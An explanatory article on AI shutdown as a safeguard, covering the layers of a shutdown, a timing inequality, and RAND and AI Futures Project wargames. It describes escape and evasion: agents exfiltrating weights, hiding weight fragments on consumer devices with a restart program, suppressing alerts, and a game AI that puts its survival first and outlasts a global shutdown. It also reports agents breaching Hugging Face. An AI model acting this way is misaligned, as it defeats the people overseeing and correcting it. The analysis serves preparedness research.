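# Switching off AI systems as a safeguard, and what wargames show about its limits

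## What it takes to switch off an AI system

Shutdown means stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from running. The most common reply to the fear that such a system might one day do great harm is that people can always shut it down, because AI is software that needs computers and electricity, and people control both. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Donald Trump giving a version of this reply, that we "always have something to stop them". In this debate, a kill switch is any mechanism prepared in advance for stopping an AI system quickly.

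Sometimes an AI system can simply be switched off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and on the company's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The shutdown needed no physical intervention because Anthropic knew where its models ran and obeyed the order, and the models themselves had no part in the dispute. With a dangerous system, all of these conditions might be missing.

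### What there is to switch off

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until a computer loads it, and each running copy is called an instance. "Turning off the AI" can therefore mean several different jobs.

Stopping one instance of a model is about as easy as closing a program, but anyone with access to the weights can start another a moment later. Stopping every copy means halting all the instances that the developer and its cloud partners run. Shutting down a data centre stops everything running there, including other models and the work of unrelated customers. The developer cannot switch off copies on machines that neither it nor its partners control. Such copies may exist because the developer published the weights, a thief stole them, or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a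 command line) copied them out.

A strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, even on the developer's own premises, as Axios notes. It needs many computers partly because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, while a leading AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most. The operator therefore splits the weights across a group of chips, each of which computes part of every answer. Each group runs one instance of the model, which can serve many users at once. A popular model needs many such groups, often in several data centres, and a program called a load balancer sends each request to a group with spare capacity. If one group breaks down, the load balancer sends its requests to others. Engineers build services this way so that a fire or a power cut will not interrupt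 them, but it also means that unplugging one machine will not stop the service.

Agents add a further complication because they have two parts. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, gives the model its task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The harness may run on a customer's computer while the model runs in a data centre on another continent. Stopping either one halts the agent, but different people control them.

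Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as writing 60 trillion, which would keep one copy writing 50 tokens a second busy for about 38,000 years. So a company with enough chips to train a large model can run a huge number of copies of it, and someone who has the weights needs only a server or two to run one copy. This matters for proposals that put the switch in the data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between them, and proposes choosing which data centres to oversee by their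 computing capacity. A capacity threshold high enough to single out training sites would miss a stray copy on a rented server.

Loss of control is the usual term for a situation in which people can no longer stop an AI system, though definitions differ on where it begins. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which general-purpose AI is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets a lower bar. It requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The International AI Safety Report's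 definition suits the subject of shutdown better because it depends on whether people can regain control, and at what cost. Under that definition, an agent that misbehaves badly but then halts on command has not escaped control.

### Six conditions

A shutdown works only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides to stop it.
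3. The order reaches whoever controls the machines.
4. They carry it out.
5. The system stays off.
6. People can bear the loss of whatever depends on the system.

Detecting when an AI system is misbehaving is already unreliable. Developers use AI models to monitor other AI models and flag what looks like sabotage. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. It caught the other 12 only on some runs. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the figures describe only one point in time. Better monitoring would still leave a gap because, as Somani and colleagues point out, anyone can run and modify an openly published model with little or no oversight.

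An alert is useful only if it leads to the right decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by agents in a test on 27 June 2026, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has since overhauled its procedure, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so doubt now leads to a pause.

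Elsewhere it is often unclear who could give the order. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the controls of a typical AI developer from public documents. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it. The documents mention a power to pause or restrict without naming anyone who holds it. Companies may well have such a person and not say so, but an outsider cannot check. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

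The person who decides to switch off an AI system seldom directly controls the machines. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides an intervention into a level, an owner and an action. The intervention level is the layer of technology at which someone could act, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications through which an AI system takes action. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can execute the order, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The intervention action is what the intervention owner then does, and at every level the options range from narrow to sweeping. On a network, the intervention owner might block one address or cut the links between many; with hardware, it might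 disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

The right combination of measures depends on the incident. Against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address, an account's access or a harness could be enough. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among their owners. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive action that would halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. The campaign group ControlAI, arguing for such mechanisms in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them. This is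 an advocate's guess rather than a measurement, but the June order to Anthropic does not refute it, because in that case the government was dealing with a single company about its own product.

Once the order reaches the right people, carrying it out may be the easy part. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, provided that defenders know where the system is running, but he calls a global cutoff almost impossible. Even cutting the power locally can take more than unplugging a cable, because many data centres have their own backup power, which *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists among the obstacles.

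Keeping the system off is a separate task, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. Containment stops the incident by taking away computing, networks or power. Threat neutralisation removes the cause, and it has to happen before anyone lifts the containment, or the situation will return to what it was before the shutdown. Sometimes this happens by default, when the power comes back and the servers restart and load the same software. Gruetzemacher also describes how a system could do it deliberately, by hiding pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when reports suggest that the restrictions are easing. He concedes that the restarted model would be very slow, and the system would first need login details for all those devices. The scenario is speculative, but it describes a shutdown that fails despite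 meeting the first four conditions.

The last condition concerns the people and organisations that rely on AI. Writing about the several kill-switch bills before the US Congress in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and workflows around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it. When Anthropic abruptly disabled two models, its other models stayed up and customers could switch to them. The decision would be much harder if a hospital or power grid had no such substitute. Gruetzemacher counts this dependence as a route to loss of control even if no AI resists. Over the years, people lose the skills that AI has replaced, until they cannot collectively decide to shut the systems off. He proposes preparing food, medicine and power supplies for an interruption, because he argues that leaders who expect manageable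 harm are more likely to authorise a shutdown when one is necessary.

Developers are reluctant too, on a smaller scale, because switching off a product costs money and gives competitors an advantage. Vermeer tells Hall that the incentives discourage using a kill switch even where one is trivial to build.

### The time limit

Meeting every condition is no help if it happens too late. The requirement fits on one line:

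time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < the shorter of (time to serious harm, time to copy itself elsewhere)

All the times are counted from the start of the dangerous behaviour, and the time to execute includes getting the order to the right people. The copying deadline is there because once a copy is finished, stopping the original system on its known machines leaves the copy running.

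In an example with invented numbers, an agent starts sending its one terabyte of weights to an outside server at one gigabit a second. The transfer takes about 133 minutes, and serious harm would follow after six hours. If staff need 45 minutes to detect the transfer, 30 to decide and 15 to execute the shutdown, they finish after 90 minutes, 43 minutes before the transfer would end. On a connection ten times faster, the transfer ends after 13 minutes, long before staff detect it. On one ten times slower, it takes 22 hours, so the deadline becomes the six hours to serious harm. Capping the rate of outgoing data can therefore help a shutdown succeed as much as a faster staff response can.

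The time it takes to detect a problem is easy to underestimate. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their in-house agents after a working session ends. If the session in the example lasts three hours and the monitor reads the record only then, the order to stop comes at 225 minutes, an hour and a half after the copy is complete. The same study lists among its hazards a command to kill an instance that arrives after the damage is done. It gives two ways this can happen, neither of which involves a broken component: the signal waits in a queue before it reaches the person responsible, or that person sees the problem at once but the organisation's procedure uses up the time.

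OpenAI's 30-minute limit covers only the time to decide on a shutdown, not the other steps. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, Axios reports. If so, half an hour would have been ample time to decide, but OpenAI made this assessment after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The company says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, which would cut the time to decide to almost nothing but cause some false alarms.

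We can only guess how much time there would be in a serious emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread across networks in minutes. But some industrial accidents also happen quickly. Pressure in a chemical reactor can run away in seconds, so plants respond automatically instead of waiting for a person to decide.

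### Why industrial emergency stops are an imperfect model

Emergency shutdown systems are standard in heavy industry. A refinery or chemical plant has a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and a valve or circuit breaker. It is normally separate from the controls that run the plant from day to day. When pressure passes a set limit, the logic unit closes the valve automatically. Designers also make equipment fail into a safe state, so a spring shuts the valve if its power fails. Many nuclear reactors use the same principle in their emergency shutdown, called a scram. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in if the current is lost. The core still gives off heat and needs cooling, but engineers can predict how quickly that heat will decline.

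Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes something similar for AI in his interview with Hall: chips that stop working unless they receive a permission message every minute. The authorities could halt the chips simply by no longer sending the message. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips with a comparable operating licence. Axios reports that, according to the think tank, existing versions need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips include the mechanism.

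This need for hardening weakens the comparison with industry, because nothing in a refinery tries to defeat the shutoff valve. Gruetzemacher uses this difference to match the type of containment to the incident. Some losses of control would be accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, and these end when someone breaks the connection. For them he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, with disconnection as the default if the breaker fails. Other incidents would involve a system that adapts to the response. Experiments would have to show whether AI systems would do this, but if they did, a breaker that trips automatically and resets quickly would be unsuitable, and operators would have to keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

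Because of this difference, multiplying the probabilities of the conditions is almost no use for estimating whether a shutdown would work against a capable adversary. If each of the first five conditions holds 95% of the time, multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, so a series of very reliable steps fails nearly one time in four. The calculation does show why a shutdown plan shouldn't be judged by its most reliable step.

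If each of the five steps fails 5% of the time, the chain works 75% of the time when no two steps ever fail together, about 77% when failures are independent, and 95% when the steps always fail together. Failures that coincide therefore improve the odds, as long as the 5% rate holds. But that rate presumably comes from drills and ordinary faults, and an adversary can choose when to act. An AI system that had gained control of a company's internal network might suppress the alert, send the staff on call a false all-clear and hold up the order to the data centre. That one break-in would defeat three steps, however reliable they are on ordinary days. With two independent tries at 77%, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, but if the same intruder is still in the network, the second try fails for the same reason as the first.

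Safeguards can weaken together without any adversary. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a single set of company policies governs what an agent may do, how closely people review its work and which events raise an alarm. Under pressure to be productive, staff grant exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of work grows. Each change is reasonable, but together they leave several layers of protection with the same gaps. Carlucci and colleagues also decided against multiplying probabilities step by step in their own study, partly because there is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps and partly because no catastrophic case has occurred that could provide the numbers.

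Because there is no record of real cases, much of the thinking about such emergencies relies on wargames, which are simulated conflicts or crises in which people make decisions in assigned roles and see the consequences. In one RAND series, participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council that must recommend how the government should respond to a scenario involving advanced AI.

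## Four RAND exercises on rogue AI agents

Robot Insurgency is the scenario in that series that bears most directly on shutdown. In it, the United States is attacked by rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside human control and against their operators' wishes. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players in every run wanted to switch off the machines under attack but doubted whether the government could do so on a large scale.

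### How RAND ran the exercise

Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise, a wargame in which participants talk through their response to a scenario. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who weigh security questions before they reach the President. They had to represent the interests of their assigned post without imitating anyone who has held it. A facilitator ran the game and chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor.

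The game had two turns. In each, an expert briefed the players and answered their questions. The players then discussed what the events meant for national security, considered courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs and recommended one to the President. At the end, the facilitator asked them to reassess their choices. Some groups also discussed what the government could have done beforehand. RAND set the story in the near future and told players to assume that politics, technology and the known weaknesses of computer systems had hardly changed.

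The organisers kept the game short so they could repeat it with many different people. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its policy on advanced AI in response to crises, because nobody can foresee the technology's effects in enough detail to legislate for them in advance. Officials can still prepare, so RAND wanted to learn which judgements they would try to make in a crisis, and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had. Notetakers recorded the discussions, which had no score or winner, and RAND analysts who had watched the games compared the notes afterwards.

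Smith and colleagues list the following players:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations, and in two of the groups principals played roles they knew at first hand. Run 4 consisted entirely of current and former officials, while junior analysts made up three quarters of run 3. A worry that came up in all four runs therefore came from more than one profession.

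RAND invited officials from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency works with the owners of power grids and water plants. Former Homeland Security officials may have taken part, but the omission matters because some of the players' questions fall within the cybersecurity agency's work.

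### From a cyberattack to a rogue AI

Turn 1 begins with a huge cyberattack on cyber-physical systems (machines and facilities controlled by networked software), including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack, and their options include shutting down digital systems.

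Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and have begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Switching off a hijacked car stops it from hurting anyone, but may not stop the AI agent that hijacked it. The computer in a car or a drone is usually too small to run a leading model, so the agent could well be running in a data centre and sending commands over the network. It would then keep running and could take over another machine. The published scenario doesn't specify where the agents' models ran. The players discussed shutting down both the machines and the agents, but most of what they learned about shutdown concerns cars, robots and infrastructure.

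### No list of what to unplug

All four groups questioned whether a wide shutdown of cyber-physical systems was feasible and whether the United States had the means to attempt one. They then asked for a way to stop only the riskiest systems. To do that, the government would need to know which systems are in use across the country, which share the weakness the attackers exploited, and who can stop each one. The players did not know whether such a coordinated shutdown was possible either.

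They also wanted to know which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the attackers reached it. They had no such list, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's sixteen critical infrastructure sectors instead. These sectors, which include energy, financial services, and food and agriculture, are too broad to tell an official which water plant to disconnect first, even though they identify water supply as important.

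Unplugging a water plant would normally mean cutting its connection to outside networks and leaving the pumps on. The plant can keep supplying water as long as its staff can run it by hand, so manual backups are as important as shutdown switches. Timing also matters, because cutting the connection keeps an intruder out but may not stop malicious software already inside.

Private companies make, sell and operate most of these machines, so the players concluded that any shutdown would need the companies' cooperation. Many of the robots are imported, so foreign companies would be involved too. Suppose a Chinese firm built a fleet of delivery robots, an American firm operates it and another company hosts the control software. An official in Washington who wants to stop the robots may have to deal with all three, including one in a country the official suspects of the attack.

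Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. A stop command works only if the robot's software carries it out, and an agent that has taken over the software can ignore the command. A switch that cuts the current to the motors avoids this problem. But someone has to go and press it, which is slow when there are thousands of robots in different cities. A switch that responds to a remote signal is faster, but it gives an attacker something new to break into.

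Two groups returned to these switches when they considered what the government could have done before the crisis. They doubted that officials could work with so many manufacturers, and they raised concerns about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues do not elaborate on these concerns, but anyone who can stop every car in a city, whether a government or a hacker, has a great deal of power over the people in them.

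The players expected their emergency measures to harm the economy and society, but they did not know how badly and asked for estimates. They also wanted shutdown plans that would spare residents from catastrophe.

### Why attribution held up the response

The players had no information in turn 1 about who was behind the attack. Every group argued over this question of attribution, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another.

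Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses conflict, because the United States could hardly seek China's close cooperation on computer security while rushing forces towards Taiwan.

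A wrong guess could therefore be disastrous. If officials mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, they would antagonise a country whose help they needed and might start a war, while the opposite mistake would have them sharing information with the attacker. Waiting for proof avoids both mistakes but gives any rogue agents more time to spread. In the scenario the proof took a week, but an agent with a fast connection might copy its weights in minutes or hours.

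The players did not know who was responsible and worried about further attacks. This uncertainty inclined them to respond more aggressively and to take preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. At least part of a shutdown could therefore begin before the attacker was identified. Isolating a data centre could still be regretted, though, because if the suspicion is wrong, its customers lose their service needlessly.

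Players wanted to establish where the agents came from and whether the attack was deliberate. If investigators traced the agents to a Chinese company, they still might not know whether the agents were a weapon or had escaped from a test. If the agents had escaped, the company's engineers could be the people who knew best how to stop them.

The evidence would be hard to gather. The government can see little of what an AI system does on private networks, so it would depend on the networks' owners for information. Players wanted to capture versions of the model and study them quickly. They noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need AI companies to help analyze them. A hasty shutdown could destroy some evidence, because cutting the power to a computer erases its working memory.

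### Responding after the agents had spread

In turn 2 the players knew what they were facing, but many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. All four groups also wanted China's help. They wished the two governments already had a private channel for discussing rogue AI, since there would be little time to set one up during the crisis.

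Any of these plans would require the government to coordinate with companies and other countries. One of the four groups pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Shutdown orders might then fail to arrive, as they might within a single company whose network an AI controls, and a manager who did receive one could not be sure it was genuine. The group asked for secure communications to be set up before a crisis. Surprisingly, no other group raised this problem, given how much else depended on communication.

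Every group thought that the agents might have damaged essential systems beyond easy recovery, and wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Players also had to guess at the agents' goals. They wanted to understand better how a rogue AI might think, partly so that they could communicate with it, and they asked for rules of engagement against an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks.

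Two groups discussed what the public should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to help, possibly by destroying machines that posed a danger. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse.

In all four runs, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI too, and they wanted plans for developing it quickly during an attack. A government that disconnects data centres in a broad shutdown to stop rogue agents may also cut off its own defensive AI, unless it knows what is running where.

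### The script assumed the spread

RAND's designers decided in advance that the agents would spread. Nobody played the AI, and the published design gives no sign that the players' choices in turn 1 affected what the agents did next. A group that isolated every suspect data centre and a group that prepared for war with China would both have found the agents all over the world a week later. The players learned what they were fighting only after the agents had copied themselves and the time limit for a shutdown had passed.

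The four runs therefore could not show that an earlier shutdown would have failed. Testing that would have required a turn set before the agents spread and a way to work out which agents a given shutdown would have stopped. The runs also provide no evidence that AI agents could spread this way. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, and they chose the subject because the potential damage is so large. Players who called an effective response nearly impossible were judging the scenario RAND had given them.

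The runs did test whether officials had the means and plans to respond. The results on this question are more informative because experienced people could not name a list of systems to disconnect or a procedure for disconnecting them. They also indicated that the United States had not done the necessary thinking. This does not prove that no such plans exist, since another agency may have some. Smith and colleagues also count how many groups raised a point, not how many players agreed with it, so one or two persuasive people in each run could account for a unanimous result.

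Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a way to attribute the attack quickly or assuming better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original four could show which preparations are worth paying for. The series has continued. In October 2025 Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, and the total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. But the later reports cover other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, the last of them in May 2026. As of early December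 2026, RAND does not appear to have published results from any further runs of Robot Insurgency.

### Other crisis exercises

RAND's European branch used the same two-turn method to study a simpler obstacle to shutdown, which is having nobody to give the order to. It developed the exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In turn 1, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some influence over FlowGPT's developer because it has funded the company, but acting against it would mean admitting a failure of oversight. In turn 2, a competitor appears with an equally capable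 model that has few safeguards and public weights. Restraining FlowGPT's developer now achieves much less, because criminals can run the other model on their own machines.

No AI goes rogue in this scenario, but the officials still had trouble deciding when to act. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding, and they had no independent way to assess FlowGPT's risks. One of their priorities afterwards was for governments to agree in advance on the thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

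The players in Robot Insurgency knew that an attack had taken place. A crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 instead gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The institute, a think tank, assigned them roles such as the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and China. It then added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task). The teams argued over how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the incident.

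The institute does not report what the teams decided, so the exercise offers little evidence about shutdown. One participant, Peter Huang, came away with much the same impression as RAND's players, that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a later paper from one of the hosts, deals with indications and warning, or how to spot an incident early.

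In May 2026 the US Army held an exercise that led officials to consider giving AI agents more freedom. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyberwar. An enemy is using AI to launch repeated attacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can keep up. Executives from 14 technology companies took turns suggesting responses, and military officers and officials questioned them. The organisers did not simulate the fighting in detail, so the exercise did not show whether the suggestions would have worked.

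The Army already uses AI to detect intruders. Brandon Pugh, the Army Secretary's principal cyber adviser, now wants agents that can also act to stop a breach, and he asked whether how much humans are involved should depend on the situation. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out how much risk to accept from such agents in different circumstances. The agents could shorten the time between detecting an attack and stopping it, but the Army would come to depend on software with wide powers over its networks. If an agent malfunctioned during an attack, commanders would have to choose between leaving it running and weakening their defences.

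AI companies hold exercises too, but the reported ones concern the public and political revolt that could follow an AI catastrophe. *Scoop*, an Axios article of 9 October (Curi, 2026), reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through such scenarios. The event they expect resembles RAND's turn 1 and would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of rogue agents or a person misusing a model. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow.

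In these plans, shutdown is mostly something that politicians might demand. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI after such an event and would run into difficulties. The economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many capable models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether its staff ever practise shutting down a model.

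## Games in which someone plays the AI

RAND's designers decided in advance what the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency would do. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs an exercise in which one player plays the AI and can react when the others try to stop it. Players have published accounts of several games, including one in which they unplugged the world's AI servers and still lost.

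The exercise helped shape the project's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an American company called OpenBrain develops superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It has two endings, a "race" that goes terribly for humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown". It draws on about 25 games and comments from more than 100 people.

### How the exercise works

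A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, and more than 30 have been run, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Each player represents a person or group with influence over AI, such as the US President, the Chinese government or a leading AI company. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

The scenario starts in April 2027. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and both sides are using the system to speed up their AI research. The organisers start here because they think later events are much harder to predict. They doubt that governments would make major interventions before this point, and expect them to consider extreme measures after it.

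This opening makes a shutdown harder from the start. The President can order the American company to switch off its copy, but has no power over the copy in China. Unless both governments act, some of the people who control the machines will never receive an order to shut them down.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in one game and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025). Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A facilitator from the project guided the game. Much depends on the facilitator's judgement, because no rulebook could cover everything a dozen inventive people might try. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player whose game ran for more than six hours wished for a faithful simulation of how the world would respond to creative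 strategies, but the simulation was limited by the time the game master had to make quick rulings.

When a round covers months, the players cannot act out the few hours in which an AI copies its weights and staff try to stop it, so someone has to declare who won. The games are therefore better for studying whether people choose to stop an AI, and whether they control the right machines, than whether they would be quick enough.

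Chance determines the AI's goals. Adler rolled dice for his character's values, and in another game the AI player drew goals at random, which could be aligned (matching what people want), misaligned or a mixture of the two. In at least one game the other players didn't know the result, so they had to work out from the AI's behaviour whether they could trust it.

### An AI that puts its own survival first

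Adler sat at a conference table with about a dozen people. The players acting as the US President and the President's chief of staff sat opposite him, and a man representing the entire AI safety community sat next to him. Adler played the AI, and the dice determined that it was not evil but would choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

An AI with these values is hard to detect. It has no reason to harm anyone while its survival is secure, so it might be helpful and honest for months and pass every test for bad behaviour. The conflict arises when people threaten to switch it off. If they discover the AI's priorities only then, they have lost the chance to prepare, and the AI may have been preparing for some time.

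Adler thought his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would devise. A human playing the AI can still surprise the other players in ways a script cannot. But the AI's wish to survive was decided by dice, so the game is no evidence that real systems would have one.

### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

The clearest test of shutdown in these accounts was a game played in Washington and based on *AI 2027*. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, describes the game, whose players included famous AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI in the game went rogue so conspicuously that the essay calls the event "the biggest warning shot we could hope for". The players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers.

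The shutdown took a few months to carry out. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers that the shutdown had missed. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

Most of the conditions for a shutdown held in this game. The players noticed the danger, decided to act and got the order to the people who controlled the known machines, who carried it out. But they acted too slowly to meet the fifth condition, that the system stays off. An AI that can copy itself in hours will escape a shutdown that takes months, even if every government cooperates. The lesson is to arrange the shutdown before the warning arrives, since a few months would be very fast for negotiating an international agreement from scratch.

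However, the players stopped the game while the AI was still in hiding, and their defeat was a forecast of what would happen next. The AI had lost nearly all the computing power that once let it work on many things at once, because a few computers can run only a few copies of a large model. It would have had to regain that power while the whole world was looking for it. The result depends on whether it could, which the players settled by discussion. Someone who doubts that intelligence can make up for such a lack of resources could accept everything that happened in the game and still reject the result.

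The essay also attributes the players' defeat to how much they shut down. They switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, then acted as though they had unlimited time to build safer replacements. RAND's players similarly risked disconnecting their own defences. But leaving other AIs on might not have been enough. The essay suggests that defending AIs might need to be as capable as the rogue AI and free to act at superhuman speed, in which case people would have to hand power to one set of AI systems to protect themselves from another. Keeping such defenders ready in case a rogue AI was hiding somewhere could also mean continuing the race to build stronger ones.

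The essay considers it almost certain that, if AI development continues on its present course, a single instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue at some point. The cause could be an explicit instruction, a misunderstood command or a sudden malfunction. Much discussion of AI takeover instead assumes that all copies of a model turn against people at the same time, after a long period of secret planning. The two scenarios call for different kinds of shutdown. If every copy turns, people have to switch off a service they may depend on, but they know where most of it runs. Stopping a single escaped copy causes no such disruption, but somebody has to find it first.

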